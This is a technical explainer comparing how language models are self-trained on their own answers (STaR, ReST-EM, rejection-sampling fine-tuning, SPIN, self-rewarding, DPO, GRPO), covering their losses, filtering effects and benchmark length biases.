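# Self-rewarding, self-play fine-tuning and rejection-sampling self-training compared

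## How a language model is trained on its own answers

Self-training means training a language model on answers it generated itself. A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It writes an answer by drawing one token after another from those probabilities, so its answers to the same prompt can vary in quality. In self-training, some procedure picks out the better answers, and training makes answers like them more probable.

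Developers train a model on its own answers mostly to save money. They usually teach a model a task with answers that people wrote, but such answers are scarce and expensive for hard problems, as Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Human Data*. Using the model's own answers is cheaper, provided there is a way to tell the good ones from the bad.

The methods differ in how good answers are identified. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on those of its own worked solutions that reached the known correct answer. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which trains a model to prefer the answers in a dataset to its own. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model grades its own answers. All three papers report gains, but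 the methods differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell where the gains come from.

### The loop

Underneath, the procedure is nearly the same each time:

1. Give the current model a set of prompts and sample one or more answers to each.
2. Score the answers, or select among them by some rule.
3. Turn the selection into training data.
4. Train on that data, which produces a new model.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new model.

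One pass through steps 1 to 4 is a round (papers also call it an iteration). The number of answers sampled per prompt varies a lot. STaR generates one answer per problem by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Yuan and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt, and *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) sampled thirty.

The methods also differ in which model step 4 starts from. STaR goes back to the original pretrained model every round and uses the latest model only to generate data. Singh and colleagues do the same, and found that this worked about as well on the trained task as continuing from the last round's model, and much better on tasks outside the training data. SPIN and self-rewarding continue from the last round's model. A round 3 model in SPIN has therefore had three successive training runs, compared with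 a single run on improved data in STaR.

### The two training losses

Step 4 nearly always uses one of two loss functions, or a mix of them. A loss is a number that training minimizes by adjusting the model's parameters, θ.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes given answers more likely:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)\Big]$$

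Here x is a prompt, y is an answer of T tokens from the dataset D, and p_θ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The logarithm is zero when the probability is 1 and very negative when the probability is near 0. Because of the minus sign, the loss shrinks as the model gives each token of the answer a higher probability.

For self-training, Singh and colleagues multiply each answer's term by a reward, which is 1 if the answer passes a check and 0 if it fails. Failed answers therefore contribute nothing, so this positive-only training does not push down their probability, which can even rise. When Pang and colleagues applied SFT to correct solutions of school mathematics problems, the probability of incorrect solutions to the same problems also rose, to nearly the same level, plausibly because right and wrong solutions share most of their wording.

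Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, uses the bad answers as well. Its data consist of preference pairs, each with a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r to the same prompt:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

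The reference model p_ref is a frozen copy, usually of the model before this training run. It is unrelated to a reference answer, which is supplied with the dataset. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since that copy was made. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a given change.

At the start of training, both fractions equal 1, so their logarithms are 0. σ(0) is 0.5, which gives a loss of about 0.693. Suppose the chosen answer's probability then doubles and the rejected answer's halves. With β at 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the number inside σ becomes about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.626.

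The formula comes from an older objective, which is to maximize a reward r minus a penalty, scaled by β, for drifting from the reference model. The best model under that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to p_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). Rafailov and colleagues solved this for r and put the result into Bradley-Terry, a standard model of human choice in which the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards. The one term that is impractical to compute is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The loss needs no separate drift penalty because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the reference model imposes that constraint implicitly.

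Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step gives a large weight to pairs the model currently ranks wrongly and a small weight to pairs it already ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls faster. Pang and colleagues found that under plain DPO, the correct solutions became less likely even as the gap kept widening. To counter this, they added an SFT term on the chosen answer.

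### Where the signal comes from, and how training uses it

Two questions sort these methods better than their names do. One is where the signal comes from, that is, what makes one answer count as better than another:

- **An answer key.** A program compares the final answer with a known correct one, or runs unit tests on code. STaR works this way, and so does ReST-EM, the method of Singh and colleagues.
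- **A reward model.** This is a separate network that outputs a score for an answer, typically after training on human comparisons. ReST, the method that Singh and colleagues simplified, relies on a fixed external reward of this general kind.
- **A reference answer.** SPIN treats the dataset's answer as better than whatever the model wrote, and scores nothing.
- **A majority vote.** The model answers the same question many times, and the most common final answer stands in for the key. Singh and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Huang and colleagues that does this for simple mathematics.
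- **A self-judge.** The model being trained reads its own answer along with a grading instruction and writes out a score.

An answer key and a reward model are both outside checks, since neither verdict comes from the model in training. (The general scheme of finding better answers by a slow procedure and then imitating them is older than any of this. It goes back to expert iteration, a 2017 method in which a search procedure does the finding.)

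The other question is how training uses the signal: for positive-only training on the kept answers, or for preference pairs.

Whether a method filters answers is a separate question from whether the model judges them itself. A model can filter answers using its own ratings. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this as a baseline in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, applying SFT to the answer the model itself rated highest. Preference pairs don't require a judge. Pang and colleagues used an answer key to build theirs, with a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer, and SPIN builds its pairs from the dataset.

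Building pairs also filters out some answers and prompts. Yuan and colleagues pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, leaving the two in between unused, and drop a prompt when the highest and lowest scores are equal. Pang and colleagues skip any question that doesn't have at least one right and one wrong solution.

Comparing STaR with self-rewarding therefore changes both the training signal and how it is used. It usually changes the type of task too, because an answer key exists only where answers can be checked. Comparing STaR with Pang and colleagues' method is cleaner because both use an answer key. Comparing self-rewarding with self-judged rejection sampling is also cleaner, since the model acts as the judge in both.

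### One prompt, four answers

To compare the methods, suppose a model is given this prompt: "Pencils come in boxes of 12. A teacher buys 7 boxes and hands out 50 pencils. How many are left?" The dataset's reference answer is "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 50 = 34." The model produces four answers and then scores each out of 5.

| Answer | Content | Final answer | Answer key | Self-judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
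| A | "84 − 50 = 34", with no explanation | 34 | right | 4 |
| B | Long and neatly laid out, but takes 7 × 12 to be 74 | 24 | wrong | 5 |
| C | Takes 7 × 12 to be 74, then slips again: 74 − 50 = 34 | 34 | right | 3 |
| D | Adds 12 and 7, concludes that there are too few pencils | none | wrong | 1 |

Suppose that A is the greedy answer, the only one STaR would generate, and that A is also the one SPIN happens to draw.

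| Method | Signal | What goes into training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | answer key | A | SFT |
| ReST-EM | answer key | A and C | SFT |
| Pang and colleagues' method | answer key | A over B, C over D | DPO plus SFT term |
| SPIN | reference answer | reference answer over A | same form as DPO |
| Self-rewarding | self-judge | B over D | DPO |
| Self-judged rejection sampling | self-judge | B | SFT |

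In this example, SPIN rejects a correct answer because it never checks whether answers are right. Its training moves the model toward the dataset's way of writing out the solution. ReST-EM keeps C, whose reasoning is nonsense, because it checks only the final result, 34, against the answer key. A majority vote would also keep A and C, since 34 is the most common result. Self-rewarding trains on a pair in which both answers are wrong.

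That last outcome depends on the scores. Had the self-judge given A the 5 and B the 4, self-rewarding would have trained on A over D, a pair that an answer key would also allow. But the mistake is realistic. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 as a grader on ten mathematics questions, with the two answers in both orders. It accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 cases, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked directly but still misgraded it after reading the wrong solution. Current models are far better at mathematics, so the rate is dated, but it matters less here than the way a fluent wrong answer can mislead its grader.

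### How the papers measure improvement

For tasks with an answer key, the usual measure is the solve rate, or pass@1, which is the share of single sampled answers that are correct. Pang and colleagues compute accuracy from one greedy answer per question, which is similar but has no sampling noise. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Open-ended prompts have no key, so the common benchmarks use a strong language model as the judge.

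**AlpacaEval 2** has 805 instructions. The evaluated model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each one, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model identical to the baseline gets 50%.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) presents **Arena-Hard**, a benchmark of 500 hard prompts. They come from 200,000 queries to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models. A judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 twice, swapping their order the second time.

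MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions with follow-ups in eight categories. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the answers out of 10. Li and colleagues found that MT-Bench could confidently separate only 22.6% of pairs among 20 leading models of the time, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard. Small MT-Bench differences between successive rounds of one model are therefore weak evidence that one round is better than another.

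All of these scores can go up just because answers get longer. Zheng and colleagues call the cause verbosity bias. They tested for it by padding 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list that the answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

That did not make GPT-4-based benchmarks safe. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, took the baseline model itself and changed only its instructions. Asked to be concise, it had a win rate of 22.9%; asked for as much detail as possible, 64.3%. Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

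$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{model term} + \text{length term} + \text{instruction term}\big)$$

The length term grows with the difference in length between the two answers, then levels off. Setting this term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With length controlled, the same change of instructions moves the score only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking rises from 0.94 to 0.98.

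Arena-Hard has a similar correction, which also covers formatting such as headings and lists. Asking Llama-3.1-70B for more detail raised its uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5, but after the correction the detailed version scored slightly below the ordinary one.

Newer judges do not all favor longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) padded answers to nearly three times their length and measured bias as the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o near zero, and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter version. Four of the five judges had a stronger bias toward markdown formatting than toward length, and AlpacaEval's length control does not remove the formatting bias. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still reports a marked verbosity bias in judges that also handle images.

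A judge's bias toward long answers matters more in self-training, because the biased judge may score answers during training as well as in the final evaluation. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% to 20.44% over three successive models, while average answer length grew from 1,092 to 1,552 to 2,552. They note that the added length may have contributed to the gains. The win rates are not adjusted for length, so we can't tell from them how much of the doubling came from better answers and how much from longer ones.

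## Keeping only answers that pass an outside check

Filtering answers with an answer key does not reward length, so it avoids the doubt about whether longer answers inflated the self-rewarding win rates. It has other problems, mostly with which answers pass the filter. This line of work runs from expert iteration to the reinforcement learning that developers now use on reasoning models.

### Search as the source of better answers

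Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with stones. They paired a fast player with a slow one. The fast one, the apprentice, is a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead. The slow one, the expert, is a tree search that simulates 10,000 games from a position before it moves. Each round has four steps:

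1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how often it explored each move.
3. Training makes the apprentice imitate the expert.
4. The new apprentice steers the next search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger too.

The method's only input is the rules of Hex, which also provide the check because every simulated game ends in a win or a loss. A search guided by the apprentice won 97% of its games against the plain search, while a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a tournament champion, when both ran 10,000 search iterations per move. The Go program AlphaGo Zero used an independently developed version of the same method.

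Training the apprentice on how often the expert explored each move, rather than only on the move it chose, made the apprentice about 50 Elo points stronger, although both versions predicted the expert's choice about equally well. Keeping data from earlier rounds also worked better than discarding it.

The expert's strength limits how much the apprentice can improve in a round. With language models, the expert is usually the same model sampled repeatedly, with a check to pick out correct answers, instead of a search. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, eight tries and an answer key will produce a correct solution 83% of the time.

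### STaR: one attempt, then a hint

Zelikman and colleagues took expert iteration as their inspiration. Their inputs were GPT-J (a pretrained model with 6 billion parameters), a set of questions with final answers but no worked solutions, and a handful of worked examples to put in the prompt. A round of STaR goes as follows:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question.
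2. A program keeps the solutions whose final answer matches the key.
3. For each failed question, the model gets a second prompt with the correct answer marked, and writes a justification for it. The program keeps the justification if it ends in the right answer, then removes the hint, so that the training example looks like an unaided solution. This step is called rationalization.
4. SFT on both sets, starting from the original GPT-J, produces the next model.

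The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. The two main tests were CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge with five options each, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

| GPT-J with | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| SFT on final answers, no reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
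| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

For comparison, a GPT-3 about 30 times larger reached 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after SFT on the answers. Neither baseline in the table shows how much the filter contributes, because one involves no training and the other involves no reasoning, so part of STaR's lead may come from practice at writing out steps.

Rationalization helps more on some tasks than others. It helped most at the start of training on addition, where one round raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. Without it, the model generally had to become good at sums of one length before it improved on the next. On GSM8K, rationalization supplied solutions to only 0.5% of the training problems, which fits its tiny gain on that dataset.

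On CommonsenseQA, the gain from rationalization also depends on whether the worked examples stay in the prompt during SFT. The scores in the table come from runs that kept them, where rationalization added under 4 points. In runs that left them out, rationalization added 9 points, raising STaR's score from 60.9% to 69.9%.

### ReST: a learned reward and a rising bar

A sentence can have more than one correct translation, so a translation can't simply be checked against an answer key. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) instead used a reward model, which needs only the source sentence and a proposed translation. The method started with this reward model, a dataset of human translations, and a translation model already trained on that dataset with SFT.

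ReST has an outer step, Grow, and an inner step, Improve. In Grow, the current model writes many translations of each sentence (100 in the German-to-English experiment), and the reward model scores them. The human translations stay in the pool. In Improve, a program keeps everything that scores above a threshold, and SFT trains the model on it. Improve then repeats on the same pool with a higher threshold, from a list that runs from 0.7 to 0.99 on a scale of 0 to 1. Each repeat continues from the latest model at a lower learning rate. Sampling takes the most compute, so ReST runs several Improve steps for each Grow step.

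On German to English, the average reward on held-out sentences, now on a scale of 0 to 100, went as follows:

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| SFT on human translations | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning (PPO), data similar to one Grow step | 71.6 |

Training on unfiltered samples added 1 point, and filtering added almost 6 more. The same reward model filtered the samples and measured the gains, so the result is weaker evidence for the filter than it would be with an independent measure.

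Human raters preferred every ReST variant to the SFT baseline, but they ranked the variants differently from the reward model. They rated the variant with one Grow step highest, even though a second step raised the reward further. Gulcehre and colleagues think the reward model becomes less reliable as the translations become less like those it was trained on. The reward model was also flawed from the start, since repeating a sentence sometimes raised the score.

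ReST's reward model had learned from human preferences, so ReST already trains on preference judgments, but they come from people, through a separate network, rather than from the translation model itself. ReST uses these judgments only to filter answers, and the rejected answers don't enter the loss. More elaborate losses from offline reinforcement learning (which learns from a fixed dataset) produced lower rewards than plain SFT.

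### Many correct solutions to each problem

STaR collects at most one solution per problem. Two other 2023 papers went back to answer keys but sampled widely.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) called their method rejection-sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. The first author, Zheng Yuan, is not the Yuan of the self-rewarding paper. They first applied SFT to LLaMA models using GSM8K's human solutions, then sampled 100 solutions to each training question. A program removed solutions with a wrong final answer or a faulty calculation, and kept one for each distinct list of equations. They then applied SFT to the original pretrained model, using both the kept solutions and the human ones, and stopped after this single round.

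Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 43.0% to 49.1% for the 13-billion one, but barely changed for the 33-billion one (54.6% before, 54.5% after). Nearly 89 of the largest model's 100 samples were correct, but they contained only 2.8 distinct solutions per question, compared with more than 5 for the smaller models. This lack of variety seems to be the cause, because the 33-billion model reached 57.9% when Zheng Yuan and colleagues pooled the distinct solutions from all five of their models. Leaving the duplicates in hardly changed accuracy.

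The name has since broadened. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025), for instance, describes a version in which a stronger teacher such as GPT-4 writes the samples, which is no longer self-training.

ReST-EM, from Singh and colleagues, applies a simpler version of ReST to two harder sets of problems. MATH contains competition math problems with an answer key, and the introductory part of APPS contains programming problems with unit tests. Each round samples 32 solutions per MATH problem or 64 per APPS problem, scores each solution 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, keeps at most 10 correct ones per problem, and fine-tunes the base model on them. Each round needs only one Improve step, because with two possible scores there is no threshold to raise. The training data does not include human solutions.

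Their models were versions of Google's PaLM 2. On MATH, test accuracy rose by 5.9 points for the small version and 6.3 for the large one, so the gains did not shrink with size as they had on GSM8K. Several ablations used the large model on MATH:

- **Rounds.** One round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%. Two ordinary rounds gave 41% and three gave 41.9%, so new samples from a better model were worth slightly more than extra samples from the old one.
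- **Who wrote the solutions.** Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 questions with one solution each. Training on the model's own solutions beat training on the human ones. They suspect that the model's own wording is closer to what it would write anyway.
- **Number of questions.** A single round on 1,000 questions already gave a large share of the gain.

The comparison with human solutions holds the questions and the number of examples fixed, so the advantage over human data can't come only from having more solutions.

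### Why SFT on correct answers is reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model takes actions, receives rewards, and changes so as to receive more. Here the action is a whole answer y to a prompt x, and the reward r(x,y) is the 1 or 0 from the check. The expected reward is then the solve rate:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

To raise it, training needs its gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters. Since the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, we can write:

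$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The last expression is an average over answers drawn from the model, so a program can estimate it by sampling some answers and averaging r·∇log p. Wrong answers contribute nothing, and a correct answer contributes ∇log p, which is the direction in which SFT moves the model when it trains on that answer. This estimate is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992. (A "policy" is a model viewed as choosing actions.) Zelikman and colleagues give the same derivation for STaR.

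The match is exact only for the first training step, though. After that, the model has changed and the stored answers are no longer samples from it, so the direction they give for further training may no longer be right. STaR also departs from the formula by decoding greedily instead of sampling.

Singh and colleagues justify the long walk in another way, using expectation-maximization, an old method for fitting models with a hidden quantity. The goal is now the logarithm of the solve rate. Maximizing it directly would mean summing over every possible answer, so the method alternates between two easier steps:

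- **E-step.** Take the current model's distribution over answers, delete the wrong ones, and scale up the rest so that their probabilities add to 1. Sampling and filtering draws answers from this distribution.
- **M-step.** Train the model to match that distribution, which means SFT on the kept answers.

If a program carried out both steps exactly, no round could lower the total log solve rate on the training problems. With a single problem and a perfectly flexible model, one round would produce a model that gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as before. Those would include correct answers reached through nonsensical reasoning, and any answer that had probability zero would still have probability zero. The guarantee covers only the training problems, so it doesn't prevent overfitting.

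### The tilt towards easy problems

A filter changes the mix of problems as well as the quality of answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p and we draw n answers, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Solve rate | At least one correct in 8 | Average number correct in 8 | At least one correct in 32 | Average number correct in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | >0.99 | 6.4 | >0.99 | 25.6 |
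| 20% | 0.83 | 1.6 | >0.99 | 6.4 |
| 2% | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

With 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard problems and eight samples per problem, keeping every correct answer gives about 640, 160 and 16 training examples respectively. The hard problems are a third of the total but supply only about 2% of the data. Keeping one correct answer per solved problem gives about 100, 83 and 15 examples, which raises the hard group's share to about 8%. With 32 samples per problem and the same limit, its share is about 19%.

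Singh and colleagues' cap of 10 is a milder correction. With 32 samples, it cuts the ratio between the easiest and hardest rows from 40 to 1 to about 16 to 1. In ReST, a single threshold can leave the harder sentences with no training data. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore also tried keeping the top-scoring share of translations for each sentence, which gave generally similar rewards.

Whether the tilt needs fixing depends on the goal. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) worked out which goal each way of weighting the samples serves. Counting every correct answer once maximizes the average solve rate. Averaging over the correct answers to each problem, so that a problem with one success counts as much as a problem with seven, approximately maximizes the average *logarithm* of the solve rate. Keeping one random correct answer for each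 problem has the same effect on average.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, falls in between. It scores each answer by its reward minus the average for the group of samples, divided by the group's standard deviation. In an idealized version, this maximizes the arcsine of the square root of the solve rate. That function is hard to picture, but its slope is easy to use. The slope is the weight that a method gives to a small improvement in a problem's solve rate:

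| Solve rate | Every correct answer | Average per problem, unlimited samples | Average per problem, 8 samples | GRPO, idealized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 1 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 1 | 50 | 7.5 | 7.1 |

Values can be compared only within a column, because the learning rate sets the overall scale. The logarithm would give the hardest problems 40 times the weight of the easiest. With eight samples, most of that extra weight disappears, because 85% of the time none of the samples for the hardest problems is correct. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these goals to the plain average. A model that could solve every training problem would satisfy all of them, so the choice affects only how training reaches that point.

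Strictly speaking, the expectation-maximization argument requires the equal weighting of problems, because its objective is a sum of logarithms. Singh and colleagues' formula doesn't divide by each problem's solve rate, so without the cap it weights each problem by how often the model solves it.

They also found that accuracy improved at all difficulty levels, but most on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. This is roughly as expected, since easier problems have little room to improve and harder ones supply few examples.

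### What gets past the filter, and what never reaches it

How much it matters that an answer key ignores the reasoning depends on how easy it is to be right by luck. Let s be the share of a model's solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. Among the solutions that the filter keeps, the sound share is:

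$$\frac{s\alpha}{s\alpha + (1-s)\beta}$$

Suppose that 30% of solutions are sound and that sound reasoning always reaches the right answer. If the answer is a number that bad reasoning reaches 1% of the time, 98% of the kept solutions are sound. With five options and random guessing, the figure is 68%. With yes-or-no questions it is 46%, so more than half of the training data would contain bad reasoning. The filter still helps, because only 30% of the solutions were sound before filtering. It helps whenever sound reasoning is more likely than bad reasoning to reach the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that GRPO favors correct reasoning on average under a similar condition.

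Zelikman and colleagues found that checking only the final answer let some poor justifications through on CommonsenseQA, where simple tricks such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question get about 30% right. Some of the kept justifications merely asserted that the question implied the answer. Even so, when crowdworkers compared justifications from before and after STaR for questions the model got right both times, they were 30% more likely to rank the later ones higher.

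When GPT-J sampled more randomly, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 (temperature controls how often a model picks less probable tokens), it reached more correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and its working for addition problems degenerated into meaningless text. Yet Zheng Yuan's group and Singh's both sampled at 0.7, and their models improved. This may be because their models were much stronger to begin with and Zheng Yuan's group also checked the calculations.

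Rationalization carries a similar risk, because a model that has seen the answer can attach it to any argument. Singh and colleagues left rationalization out of ReST-EM after early experiments with it produced many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning.

Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL-STaR* that, in a simplified setting, bad reasoning that passes the filter disappears over further rounds. In their smallest example, a solution has two steps with two options each, and two mistakes cancel out to give the right answer. If the model gets each step right 60% of the time, 36% of its solutions have both steps right and 16% reach the right answer through two mistakes, so 31% of the solutions the filter keeps are bad. By their formula, that share falls to 16% in the next round and 4% in the one after.

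However, the result depends on errors being random. Under that assumption, a wrong step leads to the right answer only if another mistake happens to undo it. If a model had a faulty shortcut that reliably gave the right answer on the training problems, the filter would keep the solutions that used it, and the proof gives no reason to expect the shortcut to become less common.

Chang and colleagues also show that training recovers if the model is at chance on one step and better than chance on the rest, but stalls if it is at chance on two steps, because getting one of them right then no longer makes the final answer more likely to be right. In their experiments with GPT-2, accuracy in the second case still rose somewhat but did not get close to its maximum.

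A problem that the model never solves provides nothing to train on. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2 could not start improving this way even on arithmetic. Davis and Recht note that no refinement of the policy gradient removes this limit, because someone or something must first produce a correct answer. Rationalization was an attempt to do that, but it led to more bad reasoning.

Further rounds also cause overfitting. In ReST-EM, accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but most of the test gain on MATH came in the first round. On APPS, which has about a third as many problems, the second round lowered test accuracy. ReST overfit in a different way, as its translations came to fit the reward model's scoring more than human raters' judgments. Adding source sentences alone would not fix this.

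### What later reasoning training kept

Training for reasoning in 2025 and 2026 still samples many answers to each problem and uses an outside check to score them. For mathematics, *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a 0/1 reward for the final answer, the same check STaR used. The main changes are in how training uses the result. GRPO draws new samples as the model changes, while STaR and ReST-EM train at length on a stored set. GRPO also trains the model to make wrong answers less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

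*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares GRPO with RAFT, an older method closely related to ReST that trains only on answers with high rewards, and finds RAFT competitive. According to its ablations, GRPO's main advantage comes from discarding prompts to which every answer is wrong. Filtering for correct answers also removes these prompts, which may explain RAFT's competitive performance. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) still presents RAFT as an alternative to standard reinforcement learning.

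Researchers have also started to remove easy prompts from the data. The method in *A Minimalist Approach* drops prompts whose answers are all correct, along with those whose answers are all wrong. This makes training more stable and produces larger gains for a given amount of drift from the starting model. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) makes a theoretical case for rejecting prompts that the model already answers confidently, so that training concentrates on correct solutions it has not yet learned well. STaR and ReST-EM keep training on such prompts, and a cap only limits how much they do so.

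*ReST-RL* (2025) also filters solutions by reward, but it uses only the opening parts of the high-reward ones. The model writes new continuations from these openings, and reinforcement learning trains it on those continuations instead of having it imitate the stored solutions. On several coding benchmarks, this did better than ordinary GRPO and a version of ReST that uses DPO.

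## SPIN: training a model to prefer reference answers to its own

SPIN needs only the data that SFT uses, a set of prompts with a reference answer to each, and no answer key or reward model. Chen and colleagues start from a model already trained with SFT on those answers. More SFT no longer improved it, but its answers were still worse than the references. In each round, the current model writes one answer to each prompt. That answer becomes the rejected one in a pair with the reference. Training on these pairs produces the model that writes the rejected answers for the next round.

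### From a game to a loss

Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game between two players, which are the same language model at successive rounds. The opponent, the current model p_t, generates answers. The main player has to distinguish them from the reference answers, using a function f(x,y) that should be high when y looks like a reference answer and low when y looks like one of the opponent's.

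Training the main player means making f(x,y) − f(x,y′) large, where y is the reference answer and y′ the opponent's. Maximizing the gap directly would let it grow without limit, so they use the logistic loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), which flattens out once the gap is large:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big]$$

The opponent then tries to write answers that the main player takes for references. It maximizes the average f of its answers minus a penalty, scaled by λ, for drifting from p_t. DPO starts from the same objective with a reward in place of f, so the solution has the same form:

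$$p(y\mid x) \propto p_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(f(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

This would normally take two steps, fitting f and then training a model to match the solution. SPIN avoids the second step by allowing only those functions f for which the solution is itself a language model, p_θ. Solving for f gives λ log(p_θ/p_t), plus a term that is the same for both answers and cancels. Putting this into the main player's loss gives:

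$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\Big(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

The model that minimizes this loss is both the trained main player and the best next opponent.

### The DPO loss without a judge

Since ℓ(z) equals −log σ(z), this is the DPO loss with different inputs:

| Part of the loss | DPO | SPIN |
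|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | The one a judge preferred | The reference answer |
| Rejected answer | The one the judge liked less | The current model's own answer |
| Reference model | A frozen copy from before training | The same, renewed every round |
| Strength | β | λ |
| Outer function | Logistic, from the Bradley-Terry model | Any convex decreasing function; logistic in the experiments |

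SPIN labels each answer based only on where it came from, without comparing the two answers. This is why it rejected a correct answer in the pencil example.

Chen and colleagues contrast SPIN with self-rewarding by calling its self-assessment "implicit", because it needs no intermediate reward or preference feedback. This assessment is f, the ratio of the new model's probability to the old one's. Pairs that f ranks wrongly get a larger weight in training, as in DPO, but f can't change which answer is the chosen one. A self-judge can rate the model's answer above the reference, whereas SPIN treats such a rating as an error to correct.

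### Where the updates lead

Suppose that some setting of the parameters reproduces p_data, the distribution of the reference answers, exactly. Chen and colleagues prove two things about this case:

- If p_t already equals p_data, no other model has a lower loss, whatever the value of λ. Training can stop there.
- If p_t differs from p_data, then for some value of λ another model has a lower loss, so training moves on.

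The first result follows from symmetry. When the two distributions are equal, any pair of answers is just as likely to occur with the labels swapped. A change that widens the gap for one labeling narrows it equally for the other. Because ℓ is convex, the loss rises where the gap narrows by at least as much as it falls where the gap widens.

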